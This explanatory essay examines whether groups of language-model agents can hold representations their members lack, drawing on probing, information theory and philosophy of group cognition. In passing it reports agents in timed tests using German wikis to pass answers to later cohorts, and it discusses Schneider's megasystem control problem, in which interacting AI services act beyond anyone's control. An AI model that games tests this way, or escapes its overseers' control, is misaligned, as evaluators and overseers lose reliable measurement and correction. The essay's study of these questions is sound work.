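# Emergent shared representations in multi-agent language-model systems

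## Language-model agents, their internal states and the ways they can influence each other

A language-model agent is a language model that runs with its own instructions and input text, usually in a loop that lets it use tools, see the results and act again. In a multi-agent system, several such agents work on one task. Suppose ten agents have to plan how to restore electricity to a town after a storm. After a few rounds of exchanging proposals, all ten propose restoring power first to the hospital, then to the waterworks, then to the districts from north to south. This plan may exist only because the agents interacted, or the models may be so alike that each would have made the same guess in isolation. Each explanation can also hold for a different part of the plan. Almost any model would put the hospital first, but the order from north to south is less obvious, and perhaps one agent suggested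 it and the other nine adopted it.

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) asks when a multi-agent system is merely a collection of individual agents and when it is an integrated collective. An observer cannot tell from the ten final answers, because they look the same in both cases. The observer has to know what happens inside each agent and through which paths one agent could have affected another.

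### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, drawn from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The network first replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which revises every vector. The vectors that the layers produce are called hidden states. Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, ran most of their experiments on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model with 28 layers and vectors of 1,536 numbers. When this model reads a prompt of 100 tokens, its layers produce 2,800 hidden states, one for each token at each layer.

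Within a layer, a step called attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones. At each position the network computes a query, compares it with a key at that position and at every earlier one, and turns the results into proportions that add up to one. It uses those proportions to mix a further set of vectors, the values, and adds the mixture to the vector at the current position. In the sentence "The crew reached the substation and repaired it", attention is how the vector at "it" can come to contain something about the substation. After attention comes a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately and adds its own result. One layer therefore amounts to

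new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

and the vector at any depth is the starting vector plus everything that the layers up to that point have added, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, explain.

The next token depends directly on only the last position in the text. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the procedure. The network scores each token in its vocabulary by comparing the final vector at that position with a stored vector for that token, then converts the scores into probabilities. A separate program, the decoder, then picks a token, often by a random draw. The new token is added to the text, and the computation runs again for the next one.

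Chance enters this process only when a token is drawn. Before that, the weights (the numbers the network acquired in training) and the context (all the text it is now reading) determine every result, including the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. This hidden state is convenient to study because the agent has by then processed everything it will read in that turn and has written nothing. In *Neural Synchrony Between Socially Interacting Language Models*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) record the hidden states of pairs of agents at this point in every turn of role-played conversations.

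A model's hidden states also identify the text it has read. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that for practically all settings of the weights, two different prompts never produce the same last-token state. They found no matching states in billions of comparisons across six models, and their algorithm recovers the exact prompt from the hidden states that one layer computes at all positions. The proof does not cover some engineering choices, such as coarsely rounding the weights to save memory, and it guarantees only that two states differ, possibly by very little. If two agents in a group run on the same weights and their last-token states differ, they have read different text or the hardware has rounded differently. Any trace of the group in an agent's hidden state came from its context or its weights, because the state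 is computed from those two things.

Computers round long sums, and the rounding depends on how many prompts the machine processes at once, known as the batch size. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured the effect of this rounding on three models. In a common low-precision number format, changing only the batch size moved the hidden states at the prompt by about one per cent. This hardly altered what the states contained, but it sometimes changed which token was chosen, even though the decoder always took the most probable one. From the first differing token onwards, the two runs were processing different text. By the twentieth generated token, they had different tokens in a quarter of cases.

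### Weights and context

An agent's weights stay fixed during ordinary interaction, however long the conversation. What people call its memory is usually stored text that the surrounding software puts back into its context. The context changes constantly. According to Hydari and Iqbal, it can include instructions, earlier conversation, retrieved documents and tool output, and every action an agent takes returns an observation that may enter the context for the next model call.

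Two agents may therefore be the same network reading different text. The ten planners in the example could all run on a single copy of the weights, each with its own context. In the conversations that Zhang and colleagues simulate, each agent's prompt holds its own character profile, a goal that its partner cannot see, and the history that both share. Such differences in text can make one agent well informed for a task and another ignorant, even when they share the same weights. Deng and colleagues gave one network 200 passages, each with a question about it. The network answered 66.5 per cent of the questions correctly when it could read the whole passage, and 18 per cent when the answer was blanked out.

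Shared weights also make it easier for agents to agree. If ten copies of one network read nearly the same briefing, their hidden states will be similar before any of them sends a message, and the shared network and briefing are a common cause of whatever they agree on.

### What a probe shows

Hidden states come without labels, so the standard way to find out what information they hold is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from a hidden state. For the planning example, a researcher would run the agents several hundred times, save each agent's hidden state at the last prompt token, and label it with the direction the agent went on to propose, north to south or south to north. The researcher would train the probe on some of these runs and test it on the others. A linear probe multiplies each number in the state by a coefficient, adds up the products and predicts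 the property from the total. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced probes of this form in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) and found that a network's classes became steadily easier to separate in its deeper layers.

If the probe predicts well on runs it was not trained on, the information is available in the hidden state. That information can include things the agent never writes. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites work in which probes recovered the correct answer from a model whose written answer was wrong.

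A probe can show that a model's hidden states contain information without showing that the model uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, describes experiments in which Elazar and colleagues erased a property, such as part of speech, from the hidden states and then checked how well the model still predicted words. Removing a property sometimes did little harm even when a probe could read it with high accuracy. Barez and colleagues add that good performance after removal does not prove the model makes no use of the information, since it may carry the same information in a second place.

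A good score can also come from the probe itself. Belinkov reports that probes extract a fair amount even from networks with random weights, and that a flexible probe can memorise its training examples. One remedy is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and count only how much better it does on the real ones. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent, because the information may be there in a form too complicated for a simple classifier. Rounding is a minor concern. When Khatri changed the batch size or number format, only 0.076 per cent of the probes' classifications at the prompt changed, though the figure was 12.9 per cent among runs whose generated text had diverged.

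When agents interact, a probe may decode one planner's proposal from another's hidden states even if the group holds nothing in common beyond what each member has on its own. The second planner may have the first one's message in its context, or both may have been likely to produce the same proposal from the start.

### Routes of influence

Coupling means that one agent's states or outputs influence another's, not just that they are similar. An agent's weights and context determine its hidden states, so coupling has to work through one or the other. There are five main routes for this influence.

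The most familiar way for agents to influence each other is through messages. One agent writes text that enters another agent's context, or every other agent's context if the group shares a transcript. *Physics of Agents* (2026) followed more than 10,000 simulated groups that interacted over several rounds. The groups became more accurate on questions with a factual answer, but the same mechanisms of opinion change could also amplify political bias, so strong coupling does not guarantee a better plan.

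Agents can also influence each other through a shared store, such as a database, a folder of notes or a wiki. The writer doesn't have to address anyone, or still be running when another agent reads the text. A large, naturally occurring case came to light in 2026, when agents taking timed tests run by OpenAI made about fifteen thousand edits to a few small German wikis, using the wikis to pass on questions and answers. Each agent lasted an hour or two and kept nothing afterwards, so whatever one cohort passed to the next went through the pages. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, found that an agent chose a page, user name or wording with a probability close to that option's share of what was visible. In 348 cases where the page in front of an agent favoured one wording and recent usage across the wikis favoured another,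 the agent followed the page 72 per cent of the time. The logs do not record what each agent read, so these findings are inferred from what it could have seen.

Agents can influence each other through a shared store only if one of them writes to it, and models differ in whether they do. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), one model never wrote its intermediate result to the store in 100 runs, while two others always did. Reading was more dependable. Agents that saw another agent's entry listed in a store went on to read it in 213 of 215 runs in one implementation and 280 of 286 in another.

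Agents can influence each other through common feedback from the environment, without messages or notes. Riedl had groups of ten agents play a guessing game in which each agent names a whole number and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. No agent sees another's guess or knows how many others there are. After each round, they all learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Each guess still influences the other agents, because it changes the total, which determines the feedback that enters all ten contexts. If every agent reacts in the same way, the total swings between too high and too low. The wording of the feedback also matters. In experiments with 17 agents, *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) found that changing the description of the group's state changed how closely the agents synchronized, and that the effect could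 go in opposite directions for different models. Common feedback makes it hard for an observer to separate the agents' influence on each other from their reactions to the same input, because it produces both.

A latent channel passes hidden states, or the keys and values that attention has already computed, from one agent to another instead of text. Deng and colleagues find this attractive because text preserves only part of what the sender computed.

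Agents can change each other's weights only by training together. *System 0/1/2/3* (2025), a theoretical paper on collective cognition, mentions a method called Multi-Agent LLM Training, in which several agents collaborate on reasoning problems in a debate setting, and a proposal to train models further on the exchanges in such debates. If an operator restarts every agent with an empty context, an empty store and a fresh environment, the agents lose anything they picked up from messages, notes or feedback but keep the effects of joint training.

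### Mutual information

To find out whether any of these routes has been at work, an observer can start by asking how far one agent's behaviour depends on another's. The usual measure is mutual information: how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. In the notation that Barez and colleagues use,

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and a fair coin that nobody has looked at yet has an uncertainty of exactly one bit.

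If someone tosses two fair coins separately, seeing the second leaves the full 1 bit of uncertainty about the first, so the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If they instead toss the first coin and place the second to match it, seeing the second removes all uncertainty about the first, and the mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If they sometimes place the second coin wrongly, so that the two match only nine times in ten, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

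Mutual information measures how much two variables depend on each other, which is different from how often they agree. If the hand always lays the second coin to show the opposite face, the coins never agree, but their mutual information is still one bit. Two coins glued heads up always agree, but their mutual information is zero because neither coin's face is uncertain. Likewise, the planners' choice to put the hospital first carries no mutual information, because all ten make it in every run. Their choice between north-to-south and south-to-north can carry mutual information only if it varies from run to run, so an observer can't calculate mutual information from a single run, however closely the planners agree.

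Estimates of mutual information from few runs tend to be too high. Two fair coins tossed four times will match on every toss in one of sixteen attempts on average, and a naive calculation from those four tosses can then give a full bit, even though the coins are independent. Riedl notes this bias and sorts the agents' guesses into just two categories to limit it. Mutual information is even harder to estimate for hidden states, because no one can tabulate every combination of 1,536 numbers. Belinkov describes training a probe as an indirect way to estimate the mutual information between a hidden state and a property.

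The measure is also symmetric, so we cannot tell from one bit of mutual information between two coins which was set to match the other. We also cannot tell whether either coin affected the other, because someone could toss a third coin and set both to match it. Similarly, a prompt that varies from run to run and goes to all ten planners can create mutual information between them even if no planner influences another.

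## What it means for a group to hold a representation that no member holds

Cognitive scientists generally call a state of a system a representation if it carries information about something and the system uses it in dealing with that thing. A simple example is the bend of the metal strip in an old thermostat, which changes with the temperature and so switches the heating. The claim that a group of language-model agents shares a representation can mean at least four things. The ten planners who have to restore a town's electricity can illustrate all four.

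Each planner may have learned the same representation in training, as with the priority of the hospital, or the planners may have come to share it through interaction, as when nine of them adopt the order of the districts that one has proposed. In both cases every planner ends up holding the full representation, and the only difference is how it was acquired.

Different planners may also hold different parts. For example, one has read the map of the power lines, another the crews' roster and another the flood report, so the group has all three documents but each planner has only one. If the planner with the roster is removed, the group loses only the roster. Finally, the information may exist only in the planners' combined states. It is easy to build a system in which no single planner's state gives even a partial answer but all the states together answer the question.

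### Two bits and a staircase lamp

Some staircase lamps have a switch at the top and another at the bottom, and are on exactly when the two switches are in different positions. Someone who sees only one switch cannot tell whether the lamp is on. Similarly, suppose two agents each hold an independent random bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the target is whether the bits differ. Neither agent can determine the target from its own bit.

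The target, whether the two agents' bits differ, has one bit of uncertainty, the same as a fair coin toss. Suppose an observer learns that agent A holds a 0. Agent B is still equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, so the bits are equally likely to agree or differ. One bit of uncertainty remains, so A's bit alone gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits of information about the target. The same is true of B's bit. Learning both bits removes all the uncertainty and gives 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

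| What the agents hold | Target | From A alone | From B alone | From both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same random bit | That bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Two independent random bits | Both bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Two independent random bits | Whether the bits differ | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Redundancy is information that each of several agents carries on its own, as when two agents have the same bit. Synergy is information that several agents carry together but none carries alone, such as whether two independent bits differ when each agent has one. When agents hold different parts of the target, the amounts of information they carry about it add up.

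Most targets combine information available from a single agent with information available only from the agents together. Suppose two agents each hold an independent random bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the target is whether both bits are 1. This happens a quarter of the time, so the target has about 0.81 bits of uncertainty. Either agent's bit alone provides about 0.31 bits of information on average, since a 0 shows that the bits are not both 1 and a 1 leaves even odds. Together they provide the full 0.81 bits, which is more than the sum of what each provides alone. Formal decompositions of information divide such totals into redundant, synergistic and individual parts.

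As with any mutual information, we cannot tell from these figures whether one agent copied the other or a common cause set both. The figures also depend on which target the observer picks. For example, the two agents with independent bits appear twice in the table, and only the target differs between the two entries.

Synergy therefore arises easily. If ten people who never meet each toss a fair coin, their results jointly carry one bit about whether the number of heads is odd, while any nine of the results carry no information about it. The same holds for every smaller set of two or more coins, so there are 1,013 facts in total that some set of results carries only jointly. If joint information were enough for a group representation, these strangers would have 1,013 of them.

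### Whether a representation needs a user

In secret sharing, a cryptographic technique, a dealer splits a secret into shares that reveal nothing separately. To share a one-bit secret between two agents, the dealer gives agent A a random bit. Agent B gets the same bit if the secret is 0 and the opposite bit if it is 1. Each bit alone looks like a coin toss, and the secret is whether the two differ. Together the shares carry one bit of information about the secret, but that information affects nothing as long as neither agent acts on its share.

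If both agents are connected to a lock that compares their bits, they carry the same information as before, but the lock now uses it. Similarly, a probe may decode information from a model's hidden state that the model itself doesn't use. One could say that the pair represented the secret even before anything used it, but then the coin tossers would have their 1,013 representations too, and the word "representation" would mean very little.

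Requiring a representation to have a user creates another difficulty, because the obvious user is one of the agents. If A asks for B's share and compares it with its own, the secret is in A's hidden state, and A holds the representation by itself. A representation that no member holds can therefore have a user only if something other than a single agent combines the members' states, as the lock, a vote-counting program and the staircase lamp's wiring do.

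Riedl's guessing game has this structure, since the feedback to all ten agents depends on a total that none of them learns. The total belongs to the group only if the group includes the program that adds up the guesses. If only a researcher's probe combines the agents' states, the researcher is the one using the combined information, and the group just carries it.

A shared notebook raises a different problem. Suppose a planner writes "north substation flooded, begin in the south" in a shared file, and the operator then clears the planner's context. No agent now holds the information, but the next one to open the file will act on it. This isn't synergy, because the file alone contains the whole content. The group has a representation that no member holds only in the sense that a family has a telephone number that is written on the refrigerator but that nobody remembers. The agents that used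 German wikis to pass on test answers were in this position whenever one cohort had stopped and the next had not yet started.

Should the file count as part of the group's memory? Philosophers have debated a similar question about individuals since Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook. *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (Schneider, 2024) summarises the dispute. Clark and Chalmers hold that objects like the notebook can be part of the material basis of a mind. Critics answer that what Otto reads reaches his brain through his senses and never becomes as tightly integrated as the brain's own processes. They add that a healthy person who leaves a notebook at home still functions.

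This criticism is weaker for language-model agents, because a shared file enters an agent's context by the same route as the agent's own stored memories. An agent may also be unable to continue without its stored text. But any agent with access can read the shared file, while Otto's notebook serves only Otto, so we cannot tell from the analogy whose memory the file is.

### A judgement that every member rejects

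Voting gives a group a more demanding way to hold something its members do not. Suppose three planners vote on whether the north substation works (*p*), whether a crew can reach it today (*q*), and whether both are true. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, use votes with this pattern to introduce what they call the discursive dilemma:

| | *p* | *q* | *p* and *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
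| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, but the majority affirms *p*, affirms *q* and denies that both are true. No agent holds this set of views, and none could without contradiction. Legal scholars found the same problem in courts, where a majority of three judges may find that a contract was valid, a majority may find that the defendant breached it, and a majority may still find that the defendant is not liable.

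List and Pettit proved that the trouble extends beyond majority voting. They considered all rules that turn individual judgements into collective ones, accept any combination of consistent individual views, give no member special weight, and treat all propositions in the same way. No such rule always produces a collective set of judgements that is complete, consistent and closed under logical deduction. Mongin (2018) notes in *Judgment Aggregation* that more general theorems soon superseded this one.

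The majority row in the table is a poor candidate for a group representation because its columns conflict. An operator who consults it about the north gets one answer from the first two columns and the opposite from the third. As it stands, the row summarizes three separate counts, and nothing could act on it as a whole.

Groups that have to act remove the inconsistency by giving up one of the conditions, and which one they give up affects what the group can then hold. They can appoint one member to decide, as many multi-agent systems with a lead agent do, and the collective judgement is then that member's. Or they can require a large majority. With three propositions, List and Pettit's threshold for guaranteed consistency is more than two thirds, which for three agents means unanimity. The planners in the table would then have no collective view on any of the questions.

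The members may also be alike enough to avoid the problem. If an odd number of members can be arranged in a single line so that, on every proposition, all the supporters are to one side of all the opponents, then the majority view on every proposition matches that of the middle member. A group of near-identical agents that votes this way has a consistent collective view, but it is a view that one of the members already held.

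The remaining repair is to vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from them. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, gives a more extreme example than the one in the table. Three workers who own their company must decide whether to forgo a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these premises and accepts the other two, so all three vote against the purchase. But each premise gets two votes out of three, so a company that follows its votes on the premises will buy the guard, although every member thinks it should not.

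In this case no member holds the judgement, but the company uses it as a basis for spending money. Pettit argues from such cases that some groups are intentional subjects, meaning that they have beliefs and intentions of their own. He thinks voting is not enough, because a system with beliefs has to keep them reasonably consistent over time and act on them, and a group that follows the majority on each vote may fail to do this. Suppose a political party promises in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it votes on other spending in September, it has to let those commitments constrain its decision, or its followers will stop taking it seriously. Pettit concedes that such groups are odd subjects, since they have no perception or memory apart from their members' and their judgements cover a narrow range of topics.

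Every worker understands the proposal to buy the guard and rejects it. The group's acceptance is therefore new, but its members already understand what it accepts. The discursive dilemma is not an example of a group representing something its members could not even formulate, which would be much more surprising.

Pettit's account of where the content comes from supports the same conclusion. Some philosophers, including Ruth Millikan, hold that a state has a definite content only if something like natural selection or training has given it one. Pettit replies that a group's judgements inherit their content from the words its members use to express them. This works for agents that vote on sentences, but not for agents that pass each other hidden states through a latent channel, because they have no agreed words to give a collective state its meaning. Someone who claims that such a group represents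 something would have to find another source for the content, perhaps what joint training rewarded.

The way others use a group's conclusions can also serve as a test. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency*, a study of the United States Supreme Court, compares how strongly later courts rely on a reason that a majority of the judges supported and on a stated premise that only a minority supported. Equal reliance on both would favour the view that the court has a mind of its own, while greater reliance on the majority's reasons would favour reducing the court to its judges. Anyone who runs a group of agents can make the same comparison if they can see whether downstream software follows the group's official conclusion or the conclusion most members reached.

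### Group cognition, for and against

Most groups that work together never vote, so voting is a special case. In a broader literature, researchers study whether groups can remember, solve problems and decide the way individuals do.

The psychologist Daniel Wegner and his co-authors began their study of memory in couples from the observation that close relationships foster a shared scheme for remembering, usually called transactive memory. For example, one partner keeps track of birthdays and the other of the car's inspections, and each knows whom to ask. In one experiment, they expected couples to remember less when given a different scheme, because it would clash with the one they already had. In this theory, neither partner knows everything, but at least one of them remembers each item, and each partner's knowledge of who remembers what is also held in that partner's own memory. *Transactive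 memory in small, intimate groups* (2018), a review of research on couples and families, lists measuring genuine emergence among the theory's main difficulties.

For agents, the directory could be a line in each planner's instructions listing which agent has read which document. It changes what the group can do, but an observer can find all of it by reading the agents' contexts one at a time. A store of information can be useful without being part of a distributed memory system. *Transactive Memory Reconstructed* argues that some groups of people function as such systems, but that there is little reason to say the same of a person using the internet.

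*How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (Hutchins, 1995) takes the cockpit, rather than the person, as the unit of analysis. Pilots have to match the configuration of the wings to the plane's speed, and Hutchins describes how the crew and their instruments together compute and remember the right pairings. He argues that the outcome cannot be inferred from the properties of the individual pilots alone. According to a UC San Diego course guide to the article, also titled *How a cockpit remembers its speeds*, the process passes represented information from one medium to another and includes redundant processing, which makes it robust. Hollan and Hutchins conclude more generally that the functional relations among the elements of a cognitive process set its boundaries, wherever those elements are.

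Hutchins's claim about inference is easy to accept. Predicting what a cockpit will do requires knowing about the dials as well as the two pilots' memories, just as predicting what the staircase lamp will do requires knowing about the wiring. The arrangement therefore matters, but Georg Theiner and Robert Rupert mostly dispute a further question, whether the arrangement itself has cognitive states.

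Theiner, Allen and Goldstone (2010), in *Recognizing group cognition*, examine particular capacities, such as problem solving and memory, instead of looking for a general mark of the cognitive. They argue from experiments that some of the capacities we ascribe to individuals apply just as well to groups. *Varieties of Group Cognition* defines group cognition, similarly loosely, as the collaborative performance of cognitive tasks to produce a group-level outcome, and so avoids the metaphysics of older theories of the group mind. By this definition, ten planners who jointly produce a good plan show group cognition even if each of them holds a complete copy of the plan. The definition therefore does not require any representation that members lack.

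Kirk Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, thinks a group's performance does not show that the group is an agent in addition to its members. When we say that a group solved a problem, he argues, we need only suppose that several agents contributed to one outcome, even if none of them could have produced it alone.

Rupert, in *Against Group Cognitive States*, sets a stricter test. If groups have cognitive states, those states must help explain something that the members' states leave unexplained. He considers the sentence "Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system" and argues that the company's intention adds nothing to an explanation of why a new employee, Sally, has a letter of offer and a key to an office. What individual people thought and did already explains this, since members of a committee voted to hire her, someone sent the letter, and others arranged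 her pay. Unless there is some independent reason to believe in group cognitive states, Rupert tentatively concludes that they do not exist, though he allows that future evidence could change this.

The obvious objection is that the same reasoning would show that Sally has no thoughts, since her neurons presumably provide a complete explanation of what she does. Rupert replies that people have first-person evidence that they have thoughts. He adds that psychology is justified because it captures patterns that look disordered in the vocabulary of neuroscience, whereas group states would only duplicate, within psychology, what individual states already explain. Goldstone and Theiner (2017) disagree in *The multiple, interacting levels of cognitive systems (MILCS) perspective on group cognition*. They argue that capable individuals are exactly the parts from which capable groups can form, and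 that explaining the parts does not remove the need to describe the whole.

For language-model agents, the first-person evidence is missing, which weakens Rupert's reason for keeping individual minds while discarding group minds. But the explanation through individuals is more complete than it could ever be at Microsoft, because an operator who has logged every context and every random draw can recompute each agent's output, up to rounding, without mentioning the group. Similarly, three ballots and a counting rule fully explain the purchase of the workers' safety guard.

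If a complete explanation through the members rules out a group state, no experiment on agents will ever find one. Anyone who wants to keep the idea has to argue that a group-level description can be worth having because it predicts more from less information. For example, someone who knows that every premise passed can predict that the company will buy the guard without knowing who voted for what. Rupert would call this a straightforward combination of individual facts, which opens no new field of inquiry. Experimenters can leave that question to philosophers and still test whether the agents' joint state predicts and influences something that no single agent's state does.

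### Weak emergence and Schneider's megasystems

Many claims about groups of AI agents use the word "emergent". The philosopher Susan Schneider uses it in David Chalmers's weak sense. A phenomenon is weakly emergent if it arises from a lower level, but facts about it are unexpected given the principles that govern that level. Price movements in an economy are an example. Schneider does not claim strong emergence, which would require facts that nobody could deduce from the lower level even in principle.

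Weak emergence is easy to confuse with synergy, but synergy depends only on the probabilities, while weak emergence also depends on what an informed person would expect. Two independent bits jointly carry information about whether they differ, however well someone understands the arrangement. The majority row in the discursive dilemma, by contrast, surprises most people at first but stops surprising them once they are familiar with it, even though the votes have not changed.

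Schneider argues that interacting AI services may form large, weakly emergent systems, which she calls megasystems. She starts from single models, which have already done things their developers did not foresee, as when the early Bing chatbot took on an alter ego called Sydney. Companies and governments also have strong incentives to connect their services. Google's search, mail, maps and documents share data and models and adjust to one another, and Schneider calls a network of this kind a proprietary megasystem.

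Services from rival organisations also interact on the open internet, and they may combine into hybrid megasystems. Their parts adapt to each other without central direction, as the parts of an economy do, and systems of this type are known for weakly emergent behaviour. Each company can test and correct its own product, but none has the ability or authority to control the combined system. The services may therefore organise themselves into something whose behaviour nobody planned or can stop. Schneider and Kyle Kilian named this the megasystem control problem in 2023.

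Most of these steps are plausible, and the conclusion that such systems may form is modest. The evidence for surprising behaviour is weaker for groups than for single models. Schneider cites a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which OpenAI's agents learned to hoard objects to gain an advantage over the other team. She extrapolates from this small, closed environment to an internet full of competing products.

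The megasystem idea is part of a larger argument with four premises. The first, the hyperintelligence premise, is that AI keeps improving until there are systems that are either superintelligent or "savants", with extreme abilities and serious deficits. Schneider regards this as already true because today's language models count as savants. The global brain premise is that at least one hyperintelligent AI is a complex adaptive system that has an integrated presence across the whole internet and includes or cooperates with the leading apps and search engines. The nodes premise is that people become nodes in such a system through two-way feedback, as users of social media already do when an algorithm learns from their clicks and changes what they see next. The fourth premise is that if the first three hold, those people are part of a global brain, and the conclusion is that they are.

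The argument depends mainly on the global brain premise. Schneider says she cannot tell whether it is true yet, partly because governments may run systems that outsiders cannot inspect, but she expects it to become true within five to ten years. The nodes premise is easier to accept, but it establishes only that people are coupled to the system. Schneider denies that being a node extends a person's mind into the network. A person can interact constantly with the system, and even be influenced by it, without sharing any cognitive state with it.

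### From unforeseen behaviour to group representation

Schneider calls a system agential if it acts independently and adapts to threats, and she says explicitly that this does not require beliefs or desires. If a megasystem forms and does something no developer expected, a reader might still conclude that the system as a whole must represent some goal or fact that none of its parts represents. Schneider does not claim to have shown this. Rupert (2011), in *Empirical Arguments for Group Minds*, discusses a similar inference, "the argument from individually unintended effects", as one of two main empirical arguments for group cognition.

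The way a foraging flock distributes itself carries information about the food, but so does the behaviour of each bird, so the distribution does not show that the flock holds a representation its members lack. If 80 per cent of the food is at one site and 20 per cent at another, a flock will often split in nearly the same proportion. This uses the food efficiently and looks like a collective solution to a problem no bird has considered. However, Rupert points out that a single great tit divides its visits between sites in proportion to the food it has found at each. The split of a flock of a hundred such birds is the sum of their individual behaviour.

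Agents that run on the same weights could produce equally striking patterns for the same reason. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, soon had a religion called Crustafarianism and posts about overthrowing humanity. People turned out to have written or dictated some of the posts. In the Nautilus interview *ChatGPT Gave Out My Office Address. Then Someone Showed Up*, Schneider attributed the agents' own posts to their training on human writing, which is full of religion and revolution. She also warned that models from different companies form "a new black box" when they interact. Both remarks can be true, but training on human texts is a common cause, so the patterns it explains are not evidence that the network itself holds a representation.

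Surprise is not sufficient for a group to hold something its members do not, and it is not necessary either. Whoever wrote the workers' voting rule could foresee every possible outcome, but the rule can still produce a judgement that all the members reject.

Schneider's working definition of a global brain mentions capacities that would involve representation, such as attention, prediction and memory. But a network could meet that part of the definition just because one large model inside it has all of these capacities. To show that a capacity belongs to the network itself, one would have to cut the connections between components, leave every component running, and find that the capacity had disappeared. Even then, the capacity might depend on contents divided among the components, as when each member of a couple remembers different things, without any synergy.

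Schneider also notes that parts lose some freedom when they combine into a larger system, an effect that the literature on complex systems calls dissolvence. Cells in a body, for example, can do less on their own than free-living cells can. This effect looks easier to measure, since two independent agents have four possible combinations of 0 and 1, while two agents that always match have only two. But a prompt that gives both agents the same bit causes the same loss, so dissolvence cannot distinguish agents that constrain each other from agents that a third party constrains.

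Another difficulty is determining who belongs to the group, which Schneider calls the network identification problem. A single app can serve several AI networks that each use the app's data differently, so the networks overlap. Hidden actors may take part, and neither users nor specialists can tell where a network begins and ends. Mark Bailey and Schneider have since proposed a spectral measure of the dependence between agents' hidden states, but it can only cover agents whose states someone has recorded.

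An observer can show that no member holds a representation only by checking every member. Suppose an observer records the two agents that hold shares of the breaker's secret but doesn't know about the dealer. The observer will find 0 bits of information about the secret in each agent and 1 bit in the pair, and may report that only the group holds the secret, although the dealer has known it from the start.

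## Why separately trained models represent things alike

If two of the ten planners run on models from different companies, their hidden states may still be organised alike, with the representation of "hospital" close to that of "clinic" and far from that of "river". This can happen because both companies trained their models on much the same text. Researchers who find this similarity after the planners have talked need to know how much of it existed before.

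Researchers cannot compare two models' hidden states number by number, because the fortieth number in one model has no counterpart in the other and the vectors may differ in length. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) notes that even two networks with the same architecture and training text can carry out the same computation with their internal coordinates reordered or rotated. Researchers therefore compare relations between items, such as whether words that are close together in one model are also close together in the other.

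### Four words in three models

Here are four words in three imaginary models whose hidden states have only two numbers each:

| Word | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Clinic | (2, −1) | (−1, 2) | (−2, 1) |
| River | (−2, 1) | (1, −2) | (2, −1) |
| Lake | (−2, −1) | (−1, −2) | (−2, −1) |

The simpler of the two common measures is mutual nearest neighbours. For each item, the researcher lists the *k* nearest items in each model, calculates the share of neighbours the two lists have in common, and averages over all items. With *k* = 1, "hospital" and "clinic" are each other's nearest neighbours in both A and B, as are "river" and "lake", so A and B score 1. In model C, the nearest word to "hospital" is "river" and the nearest to "clinic" is "lake", so A and C score 0.

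Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses every pair of items. The researcher first subtracts each model's average vector, which in this example is already zero. The next step is to take the inner product of every pair of vectors in a model, by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. In model A, "hospital" and "clinic" give 2 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 3, while "hospital" and "lake" give −5. Each model now has a four-by-four table of inner products, and CKA measures how well the two tables, *K* and *L*, match:

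CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²)

Models A and B have identical tables, so their CKA is 272/272 = 1, although none of their coordinates match. For A and C, the CKA is 128/272, or about 0.47.

That moderate similarity is what chance would produce. Randomly reassigning model C's four vectors to the words gives an average CKA with model A of 0.49 and an average neighbour score of one third, taken over all 24 possible orders. A raw score therefore means little without the score for unrelated representations as a baseline.

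### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they are trained with different objectives and on different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, images and texts are shadows of one world, and models reconstruct that world more accurately as they grow larger.

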